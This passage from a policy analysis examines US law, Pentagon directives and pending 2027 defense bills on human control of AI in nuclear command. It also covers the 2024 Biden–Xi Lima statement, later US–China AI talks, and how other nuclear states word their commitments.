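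The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require manual control. Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who says a person might assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that could then operate by itself. The standard might permit the case Vaddi raised, in which a president approves one broad option and autonomous systems attack their targets without separate approvals.

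Congress has added reporting duties to the directive. The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The fiscal year 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver and explain its reasons. None of these provisions lets Congress block a waiver. Like the directive, they cover only weapons, so they don't apply to software that sorts missile warnings or drafts briefings.

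The 2026 act moves toward covering such software by requiring the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this threshold could exclude powerful systems with few users. A planning tool for a small group of nuclear targeting specialists, for example, could be excluded. The same act created a steering committee on advanced AI, whose report is due on 31 January 2027. The report must include guardrails for human decision-making, but the law leaves their content to the committee.

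### "Any lawful use" and the vendors

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms became public in February. Most of the dispute did not concern nuclear weapons, but a company that accepted those terms would have no grounds to refuse a nuclear use unless the law prohibited it. Current law contains only a statement of policy on human control of nuclear weapons.

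NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The government has a good reason not to let vendors set their own limits on AI in nuclear command. If missile warning depended on a commercial model, a company that could switch it off might leave the president unable to respond to an attack, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A company's terms of service would also be an odd place for the national rule on nuclear launch. But if vendors cannot set limits, Congress or the president has to set them.

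### From the 2023 bill to Section 1638

Congress first considered a spending ban. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon system "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. A separate passage declared that AI should not make any decision to launch, but attached no legal consequence.

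Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, introduced the bill with Representative Ken Buck, a Republican. The American Institute of Physics page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors.

The bill would have covered much less than the 2022 human-control sentence, although ExecutiveGov reported that it would have written that sentence into law. The bill took its definition of an autonomous weapon system from Directive 3000.09, where the term means a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input. A program that detects missiles or summarizes intelligence is not a weapon, so the spending ban would not have covered most of what the 2022 sentence calls "informing". The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy group, overstated the ban's reach when it described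 the bill as mandating human oversight of "all processes informing and executing a nuclear launch".

The bill was more exact about what a human has to do. BillTrack50's summary of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* defines meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. An officer who approved a strike without knowing its target would not meet that test, but might count as a human in the loop. Officials who knowingly break a spending ban may also face penalties under the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending money that Congress has not made available.

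Congress did not pass the bill, but in December 2024 it enacted Section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, a milder text that the advocacy group Encode helped develop with the staff of both armed services committees. The full provision, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with the advantages of AI, including more secure communications and early warning, better planning, and better models of how weapons function. It then calls for care to ensure that AI does not make strategic forces easier to compromise.

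The operative sentence declares a US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways that might happen: AI could affect how weapons systems function, affect how the forces validate messages from command authorities, or undermine "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons.

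"Should not" is advisory. Congress normally writes "shall not" or "may not" to forbid something, as it did in the spending ban. The word "compromise" weakens the sentence further, because AI could take over a task if officials judged that the safeguards remained sound. A contractor could argue that software strengthens a safeguard because it checks launch codes more reliably than a tired officer.

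The strongest part of Section 1638 is the phrase "positive human actions." A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key or entering a code. If software launched missiles unless an officer cancelled within ten seconds, the officer's silence would not count. The section therefore favors a human in the loop over a human on the loop, without using the vague phrase "in the loop." It also fits existing safeguards, which depend on separate physical acts by several people.

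But the phrase applies only to the "execution" of a decision. The policy statement does not cover the human role in assessing a warning or preparing options, which the 2022 sentence covers with "informing". It also presupposes that the president makes the decision, and does not directly forbid AI to make it. If a system fired without a presidential decision, the part about human action would not strictly apply, but a lawyer could still invoke the policy statement because the system would clearly endanger nuclear safeguards in the ordinary sense.

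Section 1638 refers to validating messages, which adds a protection the executive texts lack. If the military proposed software that could generate a complete order, with valid codes, that launch crews could not tell from a real one, this reference would be the best legal argument against the software.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents Section 1638 as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. That overstates the section's effect, since it contains no definitions, reporting duty or penalty. Its real advantage is durability, because NSPM-11 could rescind the framework in one line but could not change a statute.

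### The bills for fiscal year 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next NDAA on 10 June 2026, five days after the president signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text.

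Accounts of the clause differ slightly. The Arms Control Association calls it categorical. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) mentions nuclear launch and lethal force together, followed by the qualifier "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that qualifier also applied to nuclear launch, the Pentagon could use AI in the launch decision as long as it judged the human contribution appropriate. The version the Arms Control Association quotes has no such exception. Negotiators could remove the doubt by putting the nuclear ban in its own sentence.

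Even if the ban in the committee's clause is categorical, it covers only the decision to initiate a launch or detonation. The 2022 sentence also covers the actions that inform that decision and carry it out, as well as decisions to stop. The clause would still be much more binding than the 2022 sentence.

Other parts of the committee's text would apply to military AI in general. Systems would have to let operators supervise and intervene, give them adequate data, and keep records of how the systems select targets. Senator Coons's bill (2026) similarly requires that operators keep a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work against adversaries who adapt. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it is doubtful that the office could do this.

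Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider ban eight days before the committee finished. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets" for nuclear weapons or for "the execution of launching or detonating" them. The committee did not include the ban on targeting.

Gillibrand's bill also creates a category of "high-consequence" AI, which includes uses related to nuclear command, control and communications. Before the military could deploy such a system, an official at or above the rank of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review. The Pentagon would have to keep logs, name the people accountable for the system and notify Congress 15 days before deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, it could give notice up to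 48 hours after deployment.

These rules could restore some of what the framework's high-impact tier provided, and they would also require notice to Congress. Their coverage of early warning is less certain than the definition suggests. The secretary of defense must designate a use as high-consequence for it to qualify, and the bill's list of mandatory designations includes nuclear targeting and launch but not missile warning. A secretary who wanted to install a warning classifier quickly might argue that it was not high-consequence.

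Another competing proposal, described in Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), would ban using AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons". Because that phrase is not limited to the decision to use the weapons, it could also cover software that helps carry out a launch. Congress would need to define AI carefully in any ban on using it for detonation, since US warheads already use onboard sensors to open the second stronglink without human action.

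| Text | Status | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Not enacted | No money for target selection by weapons without human control | Nonbinding statement against AI | No money for launch by weapons without human control |
| Section 1638 | Law since December 2024 | AI welcome, with care | Assumes that the president decides | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" |
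| Senate committee's clause | Past committee only, as of mid-October 2026 | Not covered | AI barred from initiating | Not covered expressly |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced June 2026 | AI barred from selecting targets | Not covered expressly | AI barred from launch and detonation |

The House took a less detailed approach to autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its committee draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" for the use of force and include procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end it. The draft would leave the Pentagon to decide how to apply this principle to nuclear weapons.

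The full House passed its bill on 22 July, Speaker Mike Johnson announced in *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The vote was 216 to 212, largely along party lines, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). A day later, senators withdrew a motion to take up the defense bill, according to BillTrack50. The Senate's version was still the committee draft on 15 October, when Cooper and Burke compared the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

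Congress passes an NDAA every year, so some version of the bill will probably become law. The nuclear clause is less certain, because House and Senate negotiators would have to keep it in the final text. The president would then have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override a veto.

### Would a ban change conduct?

The argument against a law barring AI from deciding on a nuclear launch is that nobody proposes to let it do so. Such a law would cancel no programs, and it might give the public the false impression that Congress had dealt with AI in nuclear command. Nearly all known projects concern warning, intelligence and planning, which the Senate committee's clause does not mention.

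The committee's clause would still be useful. It would survive a change of president, which the framework did not. It would also limit contracts that allow "any lawful use", since they could not oblige a company to supply a model for a purpose the law forbids. The John Quincy Adams Society argues that legislation could also serve as a confidence-building measure and open the way to deeper talks with China. A public law is a stronger signal than a sentence in a policy review, although it would not let Beijing check how the Pentagon behaves.

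Gillibrand's ban on using AI for targeting would be more likely to change current work, since the 2022 review called for decision-support software. A tool that ranked the targets left after earlier strikes might count as using AI to select targets, even if planners reviewed every choice. The ban on AI in "execution" might also cover software that routes launch messages around damaged links. Losing these tools could do harm, because a planner working from outdated damage reports may recommend a strike that kills people for no military purpose. Supporters of the ban can reply that a president choosing from a one-page menu could not detect a badly chosen target. A requirement for testing and senior approval, like the one elsewhere in Gillibrand's bill, seems better suited to planning tools than a complete ban.

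A president would also have a weak case for objecting that the committee's clause interferes with the commander in chief's authority over nuclear weapons. The clause would not limit when the president may use nuclear weapons or which option to choose, and it would protect the president's sole authority from a machine. Congress also has constitutional powers to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and it regularly uses these powers on nuclear matters. A section of the same draft law, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would prohibit reductions in US intercontinental ballistic missiles.

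The objection is stronger if a president wants to order automatic retaliation in advance, in case an attack destroys the command system. The president could argue that the choice of how to respond to an attack belongs to the commander in chief, and that the committee's clause does not apply because a person decided on the launch beforehand and the software only detected that the conditions had been met. A critic would answer that judging whether an attack has really happened is the central part of the decision. Section 1638 supports the critic, since no one would take a positive action to execute the order, but it only states a policy. Gillibrand's wording would prohibit the arrangement if the system used AI, because it bars AI from executing a launch no matter who decided on it, but neither bill would cover a simple mechanical trigger.

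## What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, and what followed

The Lima statement is the only US commitment on human control over nuclear weapons that China has joined. It is a single sentence that neither president signed, and the two governments published different accounts of the conversation around it.

### From expert talks to a presidential sentence

American and Chinese experts began discussing military AI about five years before their presidents made a joint statement on it. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security. The participants cannot commit their governments, but they can try out ideas that diplomats might use later. Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's funder, said at a 2025 event that it grew out of a conversation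 he had with a senior leader about the danger of an AI arms race (Brookings, 2025).

The two teams could not assume they shared a vocabulary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is one of two parallel glossaries, one with definitions by American experts and the other with definitions by Chinese experts. The first version came out in August 2024, less than three months before the Lima meeting. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

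It is hard to tell how much this dialogue influenced the presidents. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the dialogue's work as helping to inform official discussions, but the Lima sentence came out of diplomacy between the governments. That diplomacy began in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold talks on AI. Some press reports had predicted that the two would make a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons at that meeting, but they did not.

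On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, called publicly on China and Russia to match the commitment to human control over nuclear weapons that the United States, France and Britain had made. He said Washington would welcome a similar statement from them. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round that year.

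In July 2024 China suspended its separate arms control talks with the United States to protest arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was therefore refusing to discuss nuclear weapons in the usual channel when it agreed to the Lima sentence. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the route to Lima "a year of grinding diplomacy".

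*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, says more bluntly that earlier dialogues "ended in failure". That is a fair description of the Geneva talks, which soon stopped, but less so of the wider effort, because six months after Geneva China made at least a short version of the statement Dean had asked for.

### Two accounts of one sentence

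After a summit, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of what the leaders discussed. The White House (2024) reported in its readout that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published a readout in Chinese, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, and an English version, which appears in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Commerce of China, 2024).

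| Point | US readout | Chinese readout | Chinese readout in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | 应维持由人类控制 ("should maintain control by humans") | "stressed the need to maintain human control" |
| What humans control | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 核武器使用的决定 ("the decision on the use of nuclear weapons") | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
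| AI risks and safety | Leaders affirmed the need to address risks and improve safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two English versions of the nuclear commitment are identical after the opening verb, which suggests that officials settled the wording in advance. The Chinese sentence most naturally means that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but grammatically it could also mean that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control nuclear use. The second meaning would be a little wider, because "use" could include the launch itself. China's English version supports the first.

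The accounts differ more in what surrounds the sentence. The White House reported that both leaders stressed caution in developing military AI, but neither Chinese version includes this. The omission is odd because China had used much the same language in its 2021 position paper on military AI, which warned of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to global stability (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Beijing may have wanted to avoid the impression that it had accepted American limits on its conventional forces. Both governments reported general support for international cooperation on AI, but the nuclear sentence is the only military commitment that appears in both accounts, and so the only one that either government could confidently quote back to the other.

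None of the three versions of the nuclear sentence mentions AI. The sentence appears in a passage about AI, so its purpose is clear, but its wording would apply equally to a launch decision made by conventional software.

### What kind of agreement it was

The two governments did not sign a text, define any terms or set up a body to implement the commitment. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* concludes that the declaration "did not amount to a formal agreement". In this respect it is weaker than even a modest arms control accord, which would normally have a common text and a forum where one side can question the other. An American official who thought China had broken the Lima commitment could raise it only through ordinary diplomacy, and the two sides would first have to agree on what the commitment meant.

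The readouts cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but news reports made the commitment sound broader. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that neither country would turn over "control of nuclear weapons" to AI, and heise online's *USA and China* similarly refers to control over nuclear weapons systems. A nuclear weapons system includes radars, communications links, guidance computers and much else that already works without a person directing each step.

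The Lima sentence differs most from the US rule on what happens before and after the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the US rule also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Under the Lima sentence alone, software could assess whether an attack was in progress, reject evidence of a false alarm and present the leader with one recommended response. Once the leader agreed, other software could write the order and fire the missiles. Read narrowly, the Lima sentence would allow this because a human would still have controlled "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

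The Lima sentence also leaves out decisions to stop a nuclear war, which the US rule includes. It has no equivalent of the US phrase "in all cases", though it contains no exceptions. But it isn't limited to decisions by the president, so it applies more easily to a commander with authority delegated in advance.

"Human control" may also be a weaker requirement than "human in the loop". An officer who can only cancel an automatic launch is "on the loop", which does not satisfy the US rule, but a government could argue that the power to cancel is a form of control. China defined autonomous weapons narrowly in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on the subject, listing among their defining features that they act without human control throughout a task and that nobody can stop them once they start. A weapon with an off switch would not meet that definition, and so might count as under human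 control.

### Why say it at all?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that neither country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described the agreement as an important first step by two nuclear powers toward addressing a long-term strategic risk, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Free Malaysia Today reported that he also called it "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" and a sign that the two countries could act responsibly despite their rivalry.

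By this account, the statement mattered because of who made it and what it might lead to. The United States had already published a wider rule, so the Lima statement added almost nothing to US commitments, but NHPR reported that China had never made such a statement before.

The objection to the promise, as to a statutory ban, is that nobody plans to do what it forbids, and Sullivan's own remarks support this for the near term. The defense is that such a rule is easiest to agree on before either military has a program to protect. If faster missiles or better software later made automation tempting, officials in both countries could point to a promise their leader had made in person. This is plausible, but it depends on later leaders considering themselves bound by the promise, and Biden had about two months left in office.

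### China's position

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. If it keeps that promise, its only decision about using them will be whether and how to retaliate. A country willing to absorb a first strike before responding has less need for speed, and so less reason to automate the decision. Under its declared policy, China therefore gives up little by committing in Lima to human control.

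China's forces are changing in ways that could make the commitment harder to keep. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building early-warning satellites and missile silos for an "early warning counterstrike", a launch after China detects incoming missiles but before they land. Chinese officials could regard such a launch as retaliation, consistent with their promise of no first use. But keeping that promise would then depend on the sensors being right, and Chinese leaders, like an American president, would have only minutes to decide. The Lima statement does not require a person to check the sensor data.

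Outsiders know far less about how China would order a nuclear launch than about the American process. China's white papers place its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. They do not explain whether Xi alone can order a launch, how crews would authenticate the order, or who would act if Xi were dead. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and has traditionally relied on secrecy to protect its forces from a disarming first strike.

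This secrecy is one likely reason why China held back until November 2024, because a commitment to human control invites questions about which humans are involved, at which point and with what equipment. Another likely reason is that China preferred a commitment to no first use. In July 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiate a treaty on this. China already had a no-first-use policy and was in effect asking the United States to adopt it, just as the United States was asking China to adopt the US policy of human control.

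Technology controls were a third obstacle. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, AsiaOne reports, and in Lima Xi criticized American export controls on advanced technology. The Lima statement avoided most of these problems by addressing only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It revealed nothing about Chinese command arrangements and placed no limit on buying chips or building military AI.

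China also has a domestic reason to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Lonergan, writing on the security website War on the Rocks, notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. The party insists on absolute command of its army, so it has little reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without its approval.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control restates the country's no-first-use policy and its promise to keep nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. On military AI, it gives only broad principles such as prudence and human control. At a later international conference in Spain, Li Chijiang of the arms control department in China's Foreign Ministry set out a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline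 to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In June 2026, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting that weapons should remain under human control.

This does not mean that China intends to go slowly on military AI in general. In September 2026 its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the Lima principle an important point of agreement, but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The Lima statement allows this as long as humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

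### How analysts read it

Chinese and American specialists largely agree that the sentence was worthwhile and that it needs detail. They differ more over what to add.

Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Without a shared definition, Jiang warns, both countries could use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The lack of a definition is probably the most serious weakness of the Lima sentence. American negotiators accepted "human control" in Lima without having to define it, but agreeing on a definition would be awkward for the United States, which prefers the term "human judgment" in its rules for other autonomous weapons.

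Other Chinese specialists have emphasized crisis communication. Before the two presidents met in May 2026, analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post expected them to focus on channels for military AI risks, and thought more detailed talks on the 2024 understanding were possible. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that AI can combine information and coordinate strikes so quickly that an isolated incident might grow into a military confrontation before commanders regain control. People would still formally control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they would be making it in a war that software had helped to escalate.

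Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS, an American think tank, would start with implementation, by having working-level experts settle what human control means in concrete terms, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. They consider military AI the easiest AI issue for the two countries to make progress on, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. On other AI issues, their companies compete for markets and their political systems differ on misuse. Stokes and Remler also acknowledge China's poor record on earlier bilateral commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.

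Stokes and Remler argue that the United States can enter such talks confidently because it has an established policy on military AI. That argument weakened a month later, when President Trump withdrew the 2024 framework. A Chinese negotiator could now reasonably ask which American policy the talks should start from.

### Two meetings without a new pledge

Sullivan had called the Lima agreement a first step, but a year later it had not led to another. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, their first meeting since Trump returned to office. According to CNAS, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed.

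An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged the two presidents to bring other nuclear powers into the pledge and to have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the two leaders could reaffirm the pledge and extend their plans for communicating in a crisis to cover AI errors. It said that reaffirming the pledge would help the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty then under way in New York.

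When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the main outcome on AI was an agreement to launch a dialogue between the two governments. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which reports the agreement, describes the leaders' exchanges as constructive. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the dialogue's purpose in general terms as promoting AI's development and improving its governance (quoted in Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

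Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had discussed nuclear arms control with Xi, and presented the conversation as only a beginning, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The White House's account of the meeting focused mainly on economic ties. The Lima sentence had joined AI and nuclear weapons, but the two subjects were now discussed separately. In the same month, the Trump administration restated the American human-control rule without China, in a report to all members of the treaty.

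The AI dialogue then went to economic officials. In July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead it for the United States, and Trump confirmed the plan two days later, according to Asia Times (2026). The planned agenda covered powerful models that could reshape military power, attack critical infrastructure or disrupt labor markets. The 2024 delegation to Geneva had come mainly from the White House and the State Department, which had officials responsible for nuclear policy, while the Treasury has no part in nuclear command.

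### The experts' proposals of September 2026

About two weeks before the next summit, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), which contains two sets of proposals from members of the Track II dialogue. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote from an American perspective and Jiang from a Chinese one, and they did not put forward an agreed text. An earlier collection by members of the dialogue, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, had the same format.

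Sisson's main proposal is that only humans should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

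This would fill a gap in the Lima sentence, which concerns how each country controls its own weapons. A leader's decision also depends on information that others can interfere with. If an American AI agent mistakenly disabled part of China's warning network, Xi would still control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he might make it believing that a first strike had begun.

Jiang proposes two red lines, that AI must not independently decide to use nuclear weapons and that it must not autonomously attack nuclear command systems. The first restates the Lima statement more precisely. The second is nearly the same rule that Sisson proposes, so it now has support from both an American and a Chinese expert. As Reuters describes them, neither expert's proposal would stop a person from ordering an attack on nuclear command systems. That makes the rule easier for both militaries to accept, but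 a human-ordered attack would remain as dangerous as before.

Jiang also proposes protecting infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and creating a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive program might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The first government could use the hotline to explain that the response was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

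Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University gives reasons to doubt that China would use such a line in time. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their US counterparts. Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. For a hotline to work, Chinese duty officers would therefore need permission in advance to pass on a few basic facts, such as that a system had malfunctioned.

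Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### The September summit and after

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the two trade teams' exchanges as candid and constructive.

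Trump then hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies and work together to prevent their misuse. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Trump resisted curbs.

Lonergan thinks Xi's remark echoes the Lima sentence. The remark covers all AI, which would include its use in nuclear decisions, but it is much less specific and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Xi made it as a proposal to Trump, whereas the Lima sentence appeared in both governments' accounts as the view of both presidents. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains no commitment to human control over AI or nuclear weapons.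 The remark is therefore better evidence of China's position than of a renewed agreement.

The summit produced practical arrangements, which the Lima meeting had not. The two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with a session in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. These agreements include part of what Jiang and others had asked for, but none of the red lines. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

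The two governments even use different names for the dialogue. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference could matter for nuclear command. A program that sorts missile tracks is AI by any ordinary definition but not superintelligent, so an American official might conclude that an error in it fell outside the channel's scope.

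On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying the dialogue had been launched. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming, so Bessent may have meant that the process had begun, not that a first session had taken place. Public statements had not identified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. If an AI agent got into a missile-warning network, the two governments might have only minutes to explain it to each other, and a channel that runs through finance ministries would be a poor way to reach the officers monitoring that network.

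## How other nuclear states word the same commitment

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons: the United States, China, Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. In his 2024 appeal to China and Russia, Paul Dean of the State Department called the principle "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. A norm here is a standard that states expect one another to follow even without a treaty. The seven governments have used quite different words, so they may not all have the same standard in mind.

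### Five national statements

**Britain** committed in its June 2022 defense AI strategy, four months before the US review, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" implies control by the country's leaders, so an officer approving a machine's output would not be enough. The strategy does not mention the work that leads up to a decision, but Britain covered that when it joined France and the United States in the August 2022 paper on actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

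**France** relies on the joint paper. Its national report to the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cites the 2022 commitment under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. A French diplomat repeated the commitment at the United Nations on 31 October 2025, speaking for all three countries (*Explanation of vote After the vote*, 2025). The Trump administration therefore endorsed the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing" about seven months before it left out the first four words in its own report. There was no known change of policy in between, so the shorter version was probably just an abbreviation.

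**Russia** told the 2026 review that it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial machine translation), with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from radar to launch crews, but a "decisive role" is a modest requirement. If a general approved a plan and software did the rest, Russia could argue that the general's role was decisive. Russia also describes its current practice without promising to continue it.

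**India's** commitment refers only to decisions. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Three months earlier, an Indian delegate had mentioned only decisions to use the weapons and said that AI could improve nuclear command systems, according to the UN transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

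In a submission to the United Nations, **Pakistan** noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supports this principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan has also endorsed the 2024 Seoul blueprint, a nonbinding summit text that repeats the joint paper's wider wording.

| State | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
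|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, in the joint paper | Yes | Yes, in the joint paper |
| France | Yes, in the joint paper | Yes, by implication | Yes, in the joint paper |
| Russia | Unclear | Yes, by implication | Unclear |
| India | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | Only in the Seoul blueprint | Yes | Only in the Seoul blueprint |

France's commitment to human decisions is implicit, because the joint paper names the actions before and after a "sovereign decision" but does not state that a person makes the decision.

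### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Its supporters added "meaningful" to exclude cases in which a person presses a button without understanding what will happen.

In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia accepted human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint" and said that a human decision-maker is responsible for using force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with phrases such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and technical qualities such as predictability and explainability. It argued that international law does not clearly define any of them.

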